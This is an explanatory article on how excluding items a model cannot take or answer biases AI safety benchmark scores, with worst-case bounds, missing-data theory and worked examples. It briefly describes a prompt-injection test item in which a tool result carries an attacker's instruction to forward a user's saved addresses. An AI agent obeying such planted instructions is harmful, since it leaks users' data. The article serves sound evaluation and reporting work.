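# How dropping "inapplicable" items biases AI safety benchmarks, and how to report it

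## How a benchmark score can rest on different items for different models

In AI research, a benchmark is a published collection of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers compare the scores when they choose one. Researchers also use benchmarks to judge safety, such as whether a model refuses to help with a crime or whether it could carry out a cyberattack. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one.

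Two models' scores on the same benchmark are quite often based on different items, which makes them hard to compare. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on the same 300 items from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents (models that act through software tools). OpenAI's o3-mini gave a usable response to all 300 items, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave one to only 116. The main score counts only usable responses, so the two models' results, 87% and 32% of attacks resisted, appear in the same column even though they are based on different sets of items.

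### The parts of a score

An *item* is one question, prompt or task in a benchmark, often called a sample in evaluation software. The *full suite* is all the items that the benchmark's authors published under its name. The *target* is the model or product under test. The *configuration* is the settings for the test: which tools the target may use, whether the provider's safety filters are on, how long the target may reason, how much text it may produce, and who hosts it.

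Configuration can matter as much as the choice of model. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, including how much text it can take in at once. A long item may therefore fit when the model is run through one provider but not through another. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, counts the model version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the decoding settings and the tool permissions as part of what defines the evaluated system. It argues that if a safety report omits these details, two attack success rates that look comparable may measure different things.

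Evaluators usually boil the result down to one number, which NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards agency, describes as "the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items". That leaves open which items. The *counted set* is the group of items that enter the denominator of a given target's score, so that

score = (items in the counted set that the target passed) ÷ (items in the counted set).

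Scores are directly comparable when every model is scored on the full suite. If one model is scored on 300 items and another on 116, a gap between their scores may come from differences in the models, the items, or both.

An *applicability filter* is any rule, written or not, that excludes an item for one target or configuration and keeps it for another. Many such rules are unwritten. An evaluator may exclude 184 attacks for Llama-3.1-8B by accepting a software default or reusing the metric from the benchmark's original paper, but rarely does so deliberately.

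### From publication to score

In an InjecAgent-style item, a user might ask an agent to summarise a product review. The review the agent's tool returns contains an attacker's instruction, such as to forward the user's saved addresses, and the scoring code checks whether the agent obeyed. This item can drop out at several points between the benchmark's publication and a model's final score.

An item can be dropped before the run starts because the model cannot receive it. Agent tasks need a model that can call tools, and questions about photographs need one that accepts images. Wang and colleagues obtained scores for 19 of their 22 models on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks that requires built-in tool use. For Command-R, one of the missing three, it is unclear from the saved record whether the model's behaviour or the routing of requests was at fault. Readers can see that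 these models are missing from the comparison. The omission is harder to see in a benchmark that mixes items with and without tools, because a model that cannot call tools stays in the table and only the items that need them are dropped.

Some benchmark designers write this kind of exclusion into the formula. *Seclens* (2026), a benchmark for finding security vulnerabilities, computes a weighted average of many scored dimensions and divides by the total weight of the available dimensions instead of the fixed total of 80. When the test runs without tools, the formula drops the four tool-use dimensions from both the numerator and the denominator. This excludes whole dimensions rather than single items, but the effect on the denominator is the same.

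Even when an item reaches the target, the run can fail. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), by default stops the whole evaluation at the first error. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that an evaluator may instead set a tolerance, such as 10% of items, and the software then leaves the failed items unscored. On a 300-item benchmark, that permits up to 30 missing items, and the next model may be missing different ones. The evaluator can also choose to score an errored item on whatever the target had produced by then, which keeps the item in the denominator. If items hang until the process crashes, the evaluator can either run them again or record them as errors and treat the log as finished.

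Anthropic's Claude 5 models come with classifiers that can decline a request, and UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes three possible outcomes. By default, the declined item is still scored and typically gets zero, which makes it look exactly like a real failure at the task. Under a second setting, the block becomes an error, and the item may be dropped from the denominator. Under a third, a different Claude model answers instead, so the item still counts, but part of the score belongs to a model that the evaluator did not set out to test.

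Conventions differ sharply on how to treat an answer that the scoring code cannot interpret. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* treats an answer in the wrong format as the target model's failure, so the item stays in and counts as incorrect. If a second model grades the answer and its verdict is unreadable, the policy treats this as a measurement failure and excludes the item. The policy gives an example of a run with four items, made up of one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one error during scoring and one unreadable verdict from the grader. The reported accuracy is 1/2, because only the first two items count. Scoring the other two as zero would give 1/4.

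*InjecAgent* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports attack success both over valid outputs only and over all cases. Llama-3.1-8B's score uses the first method, which drops the target's own unreadable answers and leaves 116 items. UK AISI's rule for badly formatted answers would have kept the other 184 in the denominator.

A metric may leave out some items by design, even when nothing has gone wrong. *MetaPI* (2026), which builds attack benchmarks out of ordinary agent tasks, covers cases where the agent finishes without opening the document containing the attack. With N attacks, S successes and U attacks that never reached the agent, the paper computes a net rate, S/N, and an effective rate, S/(N−U). If 100 attacks yield 10 successes and 50 never reach the agent, the net rate is 10% and the effective rate is 20%. Both are correct, but the net rate measures how often the attacks work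 overall, while the effective rate measures how often they work once the agent encounters them. For one entry on the benchmark Terminal-Bench, no attack counted toward the effective rate, so the net rate is zero and the effective rate is undefined.

| Point | Why the item may leave the counted set | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The target cannot take the input, such as an image or a tool | The evaluator, or the benchmark's authors if their formula provides for it |
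| During the run | The provider's filter blocks the prompt | The provider blocks; the evaluator's settings make it a fail, an error or another model's answer |
| During the run | An error, a crash or a timeout | The evaluator, through retries and the tolerance for errors |
| After the run | Nobody can parse the target's answer or the grader's verdict | Whoever wrote the scoring code |
| After the run | The metric counts only certain responses | The benchmark's authors, or the evaluator who picks the metric |

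### Filtering is different from curation

Benchmark authors also remove faulty items, such as a question with a wrong answer key or a coding task whose tests reject correct solutions. For SWE-bench Verified, reviewers screened such tasks out of a software-engineering benchmark. This curation removes the same items for every model.

Curation can change what a benchmark measures. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) drops all prompts in languages other than English, for simplicity, so its results cover only safety in English. Because it drops them for every model, the models can still be compared on equal terms. An applicability filter drops items for only some models, which prevents an equal comparison. The same rule, such as "leave out the items with images", can count as curation if the evaluator applies it to every model, or as a filter if the evaluator applies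 it only to models that cannot process images.

Wang and colleagues first cut every model's InjecAgent results down to a shared list of 300 items, which removed nine surplus records for each of two models. Dropping unreadable answers then shortened that list by a different amount for each model. Models that did better on two tests of general knowledge tended to produce more valid outputs (a rank correlation of 0.55). On R-Judge, another benchmark in the same study, they excluded any model with under 90% valid output. This removed Qwen3-32B, which had 21% of its answers unreadable. InjecAgent had no such minimum, so Llama-3.1-8B stayed in with 61% of its answers missing.

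### What a pass means in a safety test

Unlike in an ordinary test of ability, passing an item on a safety benchmark can be a good or a bad sign. In a refusal test, the evaluator sends harmful requests, and the target passes by declining. In a dangerous-capability test, the evaluator checks whether the target can do something harmful, such as write a working exploit, and the target passes by succeeding. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that although GPT-5 outperforms GPT-2 at nearly everything, a safety evaluator may judge GPT-5 worse because it can produce harmful outputs that GPT-2 cannot.

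Suppose a refusal test and a dangerous-capability test have 100 items each, and on 40 items in each test the model returns garbled text, which is neither a refusal nor a working attack. Of the other 60, it refuses 30 in the refusal test and completes 30 in the capability test. Both scores are 30% if the evaluator counts every item and 50% if the evaluator drops the garbled ones. Dropping them makes the model look safer on the refusal test, where it appears to refuse half of all harmful requests, and more dangerous on the capability test, where it appears able to complete half of the harmful tasks.

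The direction of the bias also depends on how the target would have scored on the missing items. Suppose the provider's filter blocked the 40 missing prompts, and the evaluator is testing the whole product, including the filter. In the refusal test, each block then counts as a successful refusal, so the score over all 100 items is 70%, and leaving out the blocked items makes the product look less safe than it is. How far a score can move depends on both how many items are dropped and how the target would have done on them.

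Some benchmarks count failed attempts at harmful tasks as safe, just as they count refusals. AgentHarm does this because it scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compare across three benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B has the highest safety score on AgentHarm, 0.89 out of 1, but it is also among the weakest on graduate-level science questions. Its safety score may partly reflect an inability to complete the tasks. If an evaluator dropped the tasks that such a model could not carry out, they would remove items that count in its favour.

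The denominator matters a lot because so many safety results are simple proportions. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on how often one of two outcomes occurs, such as an attack succeeding rather than failing.

### Construct validity, and why the bias is hidden

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the property it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks, point out that the items in any benchmark are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and that how the sample is chosen affects what the score can show. One part of construct validity, content validity, concerns whether the items represent all the important aspects of the property. An applicability filter changes that sample for one model after the benchmark has been designed. Suppose a benchmark of harmful requests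 contains typed prompts and prompts hidden in pictures, and a text-only model takes just the typed ones. Its score may be good evidence about typed prompts but is no evidence about pictures, so a claim that the model "resists harmful requests" covers more than the test did. Repeating the run will not expose the problem because, as Ulurmak and Kurban note, a benchmark can give the same score every time while systematically leaving out part of what it should measure.

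The bias is hidden because the score keeps the same label when items are dropped. A result over 116 items and a result over 300 both go into the table as "InjecAgent", usually as a percentage, which doesn't show the denominator. A *Seclens* score without the tool-use dimensions still converts to a letter grade on the same A to F scale. The item count may appear in a footnote or an appendix, if it is given at all. Authors can easily avoid this. *MetaPI* prints the number of successes and the denominator beside each effective rate. Wang and colleagues list each model's number of valid outputs and the scores it would get if all its invalid outputs counted as safe or all counted as successful attacks. For Llama-3.1-8B, those scores are 74% and 12%.

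Software that counts unscored items automatically can still miss exclusions. Inspect records how many items it scored and how many it could not score. But UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* lets the scoring code return nothing for an item "outside the scorer's scope", and the unscored count doesn't include that item. Repeated attempts can also hide a missing score. If the evaluator runs an item twice and gets one correct answer and one unreadable verdict from the grader, the default averaging records a full pass and zero unscored items.

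## How much dropped items can change a score or a ranking

A reader who knows how many items an evaluator dropped can work out the most that the dropping could have changed the score. Let q be the share of the full suite in the counted set, s the target's score on those items, and d the score it would have got on the dropped ones. The full-suite score, F, is a weighted average of the two:

F = q·s + (1 − q)·d

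Nobody has observed d, but it is a proportion, so it lies between 0 and 1. Putting in those two values gives the bounds:

q·s ≤ F ≤ q·s + (1 − q)

The lower bound counts every dropped item as a fail, and the upper bound counts them all as passes. The gap between the bounds is always 1 − q, the share of items dropped, so dropping 5% of the items puts them 5 percentage points apart, whatever the score. The 12% and 74% that Wang and colleagues give for Llama-3.1-8B on InjecAgent are bounds of this kind.

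Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the same bounds for any random sample in which some outcomes are missing. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that narrowing them requires further information or assumptions. For ratings on a scale from 1 to M, that paper gives a range for the average whose width is M − 1 times the missing share. If 10% of ratings on a five-point harm scale are missing, the range is 0.4 points wide.

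Sometimes the range of possible scores is so wide that the reported score is nearly worthless. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of questions hidden in stories, a content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The model answered 14, several of them among the hardest in the benchmark, and scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on each. Its average is about 2% if the blocked attempts count as failures, above 90% if the evaluator drops them, and almost 100% if they count as successes.

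Other gaps are small. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can spot mental-health crises in text, has no valid output from Gemini 2.5 Pro on 14 of 600 items because Google's filter blocked them. Depending on how those items are counted, a score that is a simple proportion could change by up to 2.3 percentage points. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives a similar worst case of 3.2 points for a coding benchmark.

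### The size of the bias

Subtracting F from s gives the bias in the published score:

s − F = (1 − q)·(s − d)

Bose, of the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), calculates the bias from survey nonresponse as the nonresponse rate times the difference between those who answered and those who didn't. An evaluator can therefore drop half a benchmark without biasing the score if the model would have done equally well on both halves. But dropping just 5% inflates the score by 4 points if the model passes 90% of the kept items and would have passed 10% of the dropped ones. A small counted set is a reason to check the score more closely, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) makes the same point about falling response rates.

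Dropping items can usually raise a score more than it can lower it. If q is the share of items counted and s is the published score on them, that score can be too high by at most (1 − q)·s and too low by at most (1 − q)·(1 − s). For example, if a model passes 95% of its counted items and a tenth of the suite is missing, the score can be up to 9.5 points too high but at most 0.5 points too low.

### An invented example

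In this invented example, a refusal suite has 200 items, and a model passes an item by responding safely. Model A can process every item, while Model B can process only text.

| Items | Number | Model A safe on | Model B safe on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts | 100 | 98 | 92 |
| Tool-use tasks | 60 | 45 | not run |
| Image prompts | 40 | 26 | not run |
| Published score | | 169 of 200 = 84.5% | 92 of 100 = 92% |

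In the published table, B leads by 7.5 points. On the common subset, the 100 text prompts, A leads 98 to 92. The ranking reverses because the text prompts were the easy part of the suite. A was safe on 98 of them but on only 71 of the other 100 items, which were dropped from B's score. B's 7.5-point lead is the 13.5-point advantage from dropping those items minus its 6-point deficit on the text prompts.

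B's full-suite score could be anywhere from 46% (92 of 200), if it were unsafe on all 100 items it never took, to 96% (192 of 200), if it were safe on all of them. A's 84.5% falls inside that range, so we can't tell from these results which model is safer over the full suite. To tie with A, B would have to be safe on 77 of the missing items, six more than A was. That could happen if, for example, B were unusually cautious with tools, but its text results give no evidence that it is. If B did as well as A on the missing items, its full-suite score would be 81.5% (163 of 200), 10.5 points below its published score.

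### When a lead survives the worst case

Model A's lead over Model B on the full suite is certain only if A's lower bound is above B's upper bound:

q_A·s_A > q_B·s_B + (1 − q_B)

The worst case for A is that it would have failed everything it missed while B would have passed everything it missed. This remains possible even when the two models missed exactly the same items. If both models have the same counted share q, the condition becomes

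s_A − s_B > (1 − q)/q

If 95% of the items are counted for both models, A's lead is certain only if it is more than 5.3 points. The threshold rises to 11.1 points at 90% and 25 points at 80%. Once half the items are missing for both models, no lead is large enough. In the invented example, model A was tested on every item, so its lower bound is its score. Its lead would have been certain if B had been safe on 68 or fewer of the text prompts.

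Manski recounts that the statistician Cochran, who helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, later judged the resulting errors too large to be useful. But wide bounds can still settle a comparison when the gap is big enough, as *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) notes in a study of poverty in Australia. Manski starts from the bounds and then adds assumptions openly, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion depends on each one.

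In the invented example, if we assume that B is no safer with tools and images than with text, its upper bound falls from 96% to 92%, which still leaves the ranking open. If we assume instead that B is no safer than A with tools and images, B's upper bound is 81.5%, and A leads. Anyone who ranks A first therefore has to defend the second assumption.

Knowing why items are missing can also narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), a study of HIV rates in Malawi, does this by separating the people whose results went missing for unrelated reasons, such as careless data collection, from the rest. Suppose a 200-item run is missing 40 results, 25 because the network failed at random and 15 because a filter blocked the items. If we ignore the causes, the bounds are 20 points apart. But the 175 items unaffected by the network failures are a random sample of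 the suite, and only 15 of them have no result, so the range shrinks to 15/175, or 8.6 points, plus sampling error. An evaluator can only do this if the log records why each result is missing.

### Rubin's three kinds of missing data

The statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three kinds in 1976, and *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* defines them. The names are confusing because "at random" and "completely at random" mean different things.

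Data are *missing completely at random* if every item has the same chance of going missing. Brief network failures come close to meeting this condition. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), which compares three successive OpenAI models on the same items, sent those items in random order, so an outage would not have affected any particular kind of question more than others. It retried failed requests until they succeeded, which left no gaps. Timeouts can look similar in a log, but they fit the condition less well because long tasks time out more often and are often harder.

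Questions left out by random sampling are also missing completely at random, so their absence makes a score less precise but does not bias it. Running more items restores the precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, points out that an analyst can compare two models' scores even if each developer used a different random subset of the questions.

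Data are *missing at random* if the chance that an item is missing varies between groups the evaluator can identify but is the same within each group. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks eighteen models by how repetitive their writing is, may be an example. Only 1.15% of its outputs are missing, but GPT-5.6 Luna is missing 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs, and Muse Spark 1.1 has no outputs for five essay scenarios. If the missing chat outputs were no better or worse than the remaining ones, the evaluator can correct for the gap by giving workplace chat the weight it would have had with no outputs missing. The paper instead rescored the models on only the scenarios that all eighteen had completed. The top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same, while seven models in the middle moved, each within its published range of ranks.

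To illustrate reweighting on the invented suite, suppose a Model C took all 100 text prompts, a random 30 of the 60 tool-use tasks and a random 10 of the 40 image prompts, and was safe on 95, 24 and 6 of them. Its raw score is 125 of 140, or 89.3%. Reweighting applies its safe rates of 95%, 80% and 60% to the full number of items of each type, which gives 95 + 48 + 24 = 167 of 200, or 83.5%. Extra text prompts with the same 95% safe rate would have pushed the raw score even further above 83.5%.

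Reweighting cannot correct Model B's score, because B has no tool-use or image results to weight up. This holds even though B's gaps also count as missing at random, since they depend only on item type, which the evaluator knows. To fill them, the evaluator needs either a version of B that can take those items or an estimate based on other models' results. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) offers one method for filling such gaps.

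Data are *missing not at random* if the chance that a result is missing depends on the result itself, even among items that otherwise look alike. Provider filters are a likely cause. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) used several models to label each prompt in a bank designed to test whether models will write malicious code. The provider hosting one of the labelling models, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 123 prompts, 115 of them from a single collection of 520 openly harmful requests. A prompt's harmfulness plausibly affects both whether a filter blocks it and whether a model would refuse it. An evaluator could give extra weight to the remaining 405 prompts in that collection, but if the filter removed the most harmful ones, the rest don't represent them well.

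Reweighting doesn't fix this third kind, and neither does more data, because a larger run through the same filter loses the same sort of item again. The evaluator has to get results for the blocked items another way, find out more about what the filter blocks, or calculate the score under different assumptions about those items, such as the ones used for the bounds.

It is often hard to tell which kind of gap an evaluator is dealing with. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) simulates all three kinds in tables of 1,000 models by 1,000 items. It lists safety refusals as data missing completely at random, because the cause is external, but a page later it treats items that trigger safety mechanisms as missing not at random. The second classification seems right for most safety benchmarks, because the filter responds to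 the same content the items are about. The paper simulates this case by picking some items at random and hiding every wrong answer to them. If that happened to half the items, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would appear to score about 75%. The paper's method still ranked the simulated models well, but the simulation hid only failures, whereas a real filter can also hide passes and may affect only one provider's models.

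The usual checks for bias from dropped answers are only partly reassuring. In *AMEL* (2026), which studies how earlier messages sway models' yes-or-no judgments, 7.09% of answers fitted neither label. Claude Opus 4.6 contributed many of these, with a rate of 22.3%, often because it gave answers such as "This depends on ...". Its rate barely differed between experimental conditions, and the main effect stayed the same when the model was excluded. These checks suggest that this model's missing answers didn't drive the result, but, as the paper acknowledges, they don't show whether missing answers in general would have looked like the rest.

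### Why a confidence interval does not cover the bias

Evaluators who report uncertainty usually give a confidence interval. Miller gives the standard error of a proportion s over n items as √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Model B's standard error is 2.7 points, so its interval runs from 86.7% to 97.3%. If B had matched A on the missing items, its full-suite score would be 81.5%, well below the interval.

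Miller's formula for the interval assumes that the questions are a random draw from a larger population. B's 100 items are all text, so the interval describes only how B might do on other text prompts. A suite ten times as large would make the published score look much more precise but leave it just as biased. If B were safe on 920 of 1,000 text prompts and another 1,000 items were missing, the interval would shrink to between 90.3% and 93.7%, but the bounds would still be 46% and 96%.

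The distinction holds for both kinds of accuracy an evaluator might measure. NIST separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. In the first case, the choice of questions adds no sampling error, but the score is still biased if some of them are missing. On small sets, the interval may be too narrow even to capture sampling error. *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the usual formulas often badly understate uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, which would include B's 100.

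Pollsters have learned this the hard way. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examines a 60,000-person US survey that underestimated Donald Trump's 2024 vote, using a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

error = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ

Here f is the share of the population that responded, σ is the standard deviation of the answers, and ρ is the correlation between responding and giving a certain answer. For Trump voters, ρ was only about −0.003. But f was tiny, so the 4,222 respondents in Texas gave an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 19 people. Meng concludes that when responding is correlated with the answer, more data can make us more confident in a wrong estimate.

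Unlike polls, benchmarks usually count a large share of their items, so a weak correlation between an item being counted and the model passing it has little effect on the score. At the poll's correlation of 0.003, a score would shift by at most 0.15 points if half the items were missing. A strong correlation can shift it much more. If an evaluator scored Model A on text alone, the correlation would be about 0.37, more than a hundred times the poll's, and A's score would rise by 13.5 points.

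*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) combines sampling error and the largest possible bias into a single number. Chooi reports that this raises one poll's stated error from about 3% to about 49%. For Model B, a standard error of 2.7 points and a worst-case bias of 46 points combine to √(2.7² + 46²), or 46.1 points, so sampling error contributes almost nothing. NCES instead suggests reporting the ratio of the estimated bias to the standard error. If Model B would have matched Model A on the missing items, the bias is 10.5 points and the ratio is 10.5 to 2.7, or nearly 4.

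Newer leaderboard corrections also account for sampling luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu and Thomadsen (2026) adjust the top score because the first-place model probably got there partly by chance. The adjustment ranges from about 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. It assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one distribution, an assumption that fails when each model is scored on a different set of tasks.

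### Which way the bias runs

Dropping items raises a model's score if it would have done worse on them than on the kept items, and lowers its score if it would have done better. Suppose a model passes 80% of its counted items and a fifth of the suite was dropped. Its full-suite score would be 70% if it would have passed 30% of the dropped items, and 84% if it would have passed them all. Whether a higher score means a safer model depends on the test.

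| Dropped items | Refusal test | Dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| The hardest to pass | Score too high: target looks safer than it is | Score too high: target looks more dangerous than it is |
| The easiest to pass | Score too low: target looks less safe | Score too low: target looks less dangerous |
| Those the provider's filter would block, when the target is the whole product | Score too low: product looks less safe | Score too high: product looks more dangerous |
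| Those the provider's filter would block, when the target is the model alone | Could go either way | Could go either way |

On AgentHarm, a weak model most easily passes the tasks it cannot carry out, so the hardest tasks to do are not always the hardest to pass.

*BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of risky biomedical requests, tests the whole product, so it gives blocked requests its safest rating. It also repeats the analysis without them. Suppose a filter blocks 30 of 100 requests and the model responds safely to 56 of the other 70. The product is safe on 86% of requests, but the score falls to 80% if the evaluator drops the blocked ones.

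The 30 blocked requests are much weaker evidence about the model alone. They may be so blatant that the model would have refused every one, which would make its own score 86% too. Or the developer may have relied on the filter and trained the model less on such requests, and then its score could be as low as 56%.

A filter on the grader can bias the result in the opposite direction. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used Google's Gemini to rate videos for harm, and Gemini's safety filter blocked about 1.1% of the inputs from being scored. Where the researchers could link blocked inputs to a search category, the rate was about 4.8% for nudity and zero or near zero for gambling, alcohol and dangerous challenges. The audit therefore understates harmful content most where the filter was most active. Similarly, if an AI grader's filter blocks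 a target model's worst responses on a safety benchmark and the evaluator drops those items, the target can look safer than it is.

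## Deciding whether an item is inapplicable

The bias formulas assume that a dropped item belonged in the score, but sometimes it didn't. An evaluator with 40 image prompts and a text-only model can count the prompts as failures, count them as passes, or leave them out. The right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to say about the model.

### The case for and against dropping

Suppose a prompt includes a photograph of a lock and asks, "How do I open this without the key?" A text-only model either returns an error or receives only the typed question. Recording a failure would suggest poor judgement when the model only lacks vision, while recording a pass would credit the model with caution it didn't exercise. Neither result measures how the model treats harmful requests it can read, which is a good reason to leave the item out.

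Specialists in testing call this problem *construct-irrelevant variance*, meaning score differences caused by something other than the property under test. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) describes how to spot it. If two models refuse harmful requests equally well but pass an item at different rates, something besides refusal is affecting the result. A common cause, according to Bean and colleagues, is requiring a specific output format, which is itself difficult for some models. They found this requirement in 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and they advise evaluators to test formatting separately and allow retries. Where possible, this is better than dropping the item because it removes only the irrelevant demand.

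The case against dropping inapplicable items is that the score then covers less than its name suggests. CHIRAL's *Construct underrepresentation*, an entry in an online library of assessment instruments, defines this problem as a failure to measure important aspects of the property of interest. Dropping items also creates a bad incentive, because a developer can raise its model's score by not supporting the kinds of input on which the model behaves worst.

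Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on the demand that keeps the model from taking the item. If that demand is part of the property in the claim, dropping the item leaves a gap in coverage. If it isn't, keeping the item as a failure adds irrelevant variance. The same demand can be relevant to one claim but not to another. For example, the maths benchmark GSM8K requires arithmetic as well as reasoning, and its creators gave their model a calculator. Arithmetic slips are irrelevant to a claim about reasoning, but they matter to a claim that a model can solve school maths problems unaided.

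### Three claims about one model

The text-only Model B from the invented 200-item suite shows how the treatment of image items follows from the claim.

The first claim is about how risky B is as deployed. A model that can't receive pictures can't do harm in response to one, so the evaluator should count the 40 image items as safe. If the deployed product has no tools either, the same goes for the 60 tool-use tasks, and B is safe on 192 of 200 items, or 96%. These items count as safe only if the application doesn't give B the missing ability in some other way. Some applications, for example, extract the words from an uploaded picture and pass them to a text-only model. In that case, the evaluator has to run the image items through the application and score the responses.

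Even a correct 96% can mislead, because the suite's mix of items is unlikely to match real use. Suppose a product receives 1,000 harmful requests a month, of which 900 are typed, 60 involve tools and 40 contain images. At the rates in the invented example, Model A would respond unsafely to 18 typed requests, 15 tool requests and 14 image requests, a total of 47. Model B would respond unsafely to 72, all of them typed. If users retyped the 100 requests that B can't accept, its total would rise to 80. Yu and colleagues make a similar calculation using estimates of how common harmful requests are, and find that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the risk they imply. To make a claim about deployment, an evaluator therefore needs to know how often each kind of request arrives, as well as how to count items the system can't accept.

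The second claim is about how good B's judgement is. The image items give no evidence on this, so the evaluator should leave them out and report 92 of 100 as a score for typed requests. Labelling the score this way matters as much as leaving out the image items, because we can't tell from B's text results how well it would judge images if its developer added vision.

For the third claim, that B is safer than A, the evaluator also has to decide whether "safer" refers to judgement or to the deployed product. To compare judgement, the evaluator should leave out the image and tool-use items for both models. A then leads by 98% to 92%. To compare products, the evaluator should count those items as safe for B and score A on them as usual. B then leads by 96% to 84.5% on the suite's mix of items, although A has fewer unsafe responses on the invented monthly traffic.

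| Claim | What to do with the image items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How risky is B as deployed? | Count them as safe if no image can reach the model, then weight by real use | 96% safe on the suite's mix; 72 unsafe responses a month on the invented traffic |
| How good is B's judgement? | Leave them out and name the score after typed requests | 92% |
| Does B have better judgement than A? | Leave them out for both models | No: 92% against 98% |
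| Is B the safer product? | Count them as safe for B and score A as usual | Yes on the suite's mix, no on the invented traffic |

None of these claims supports the published comparison, which sets B's judgement of typed requests against A's behaviour across all three kinds of request.

### How representative the full suite was

The case against dropping items is strongest when the full suite represents the property well, but often nobody knows whether it does. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which they selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences using keywords, an AI screen and a reading by 29 expert reviewers. For each benchmark, one reviewer answered a set list of questions about what it measures, how its authors chose the items and what they concluded. A second reviewer independently checked 46 of the papers, and agreement was only moderate (0.52,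 where 1 is perfect), so the review's percentages are approximate.

Of the benchmarks reviewed, 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling (using whatever items were readily available), and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Only 17.1% used random sampling from a defined set of possible items, and 7.0% used only that method. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

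Dropping items can do harm even when the full suite was never a careful sample. An applicability filter is a form of convenience sampling, because it keeps the items that are easy to run on a given model. The resulting bias is harder to correct than it would be if the suite were a random sample from a defined set, because the only proportions an evaluator can restore by reweighting are the suite's own, and those may not mean much. A poorly sampled suite can still give a fair comparison if every model is tested on all of it, but not if different items are dropped for different models.

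Bean and colleagues also advise authors who adapt an existing dataset to say so, explain each change and how it improves construct validity, and compare results on the new version with results on the original. The advice was meant for new benchmarks, but it suits an evaluator who drops items for one model, since that model has in effect taken a modified benchmark. B can't take the original suite, but A can take both versions, and A's much higher score on the text half than on the full suite indicates that B took an easier test.

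Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 (34%) include an explicit statement of the risks they don't cover. Without that information, it is hard to judge whether an item type is central to the benchmark or incidental.

### Why some dropped items matter more than others

The effect of dropping items can depend heavily on which benchmark they come from. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues), a public leaderboard from Stanford, takes the plain average of scores on five existing benchmarks. One of them, SimpleSafetyTests, has 100 prompts, while another, BBQ, which tests for social bias, has 58,492 questions. If an evaluator ran every item, one SimpleSafetyTests prompt would be worth 0.2 points of the overall score and one BBQ question about 0.0003. Readers told only that "1% of items" were missing could therefore infer almost nothing about the possible effect.

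The components also differ in how well they separate models. Stewart and colleagues examined results for 81 models on the four components that might measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Average pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94 on three of them (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful prompts from XSTest), and almost every model passed almost every item. The average on HarmBench was 0.67. Only the HarmBench results varied enough to model item by item, and the analysis used 398 of its 400 items.

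Suppose a model scores 93% on SimpleSafetyTests and 67% on HarmBench, and an evaluator drops a fifth of the items from one of them. This could raise the SimpleSafetyTests score by at most 7 points, because the model failed only 7 of the 100 items. It could raise the HarmBench score by almost 17 points if all 80 of the dropped items, out of 400, were among the model's 132 failures. The overall score is an average of five components, so it would rise by at most 1.4 points in the first case and 3.4 in the second.

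The contrast is greater when a whole component is dropped. If a model scored 93% on each of the three easy components and 67% on HarmBench, its overall average would be 86.5%. Dropping HarmBench would raise the average to 93%, while dropping one of the easy components would lower it to about 84%. A model that skipped HarmBench would also skip most of the items on which models differ.

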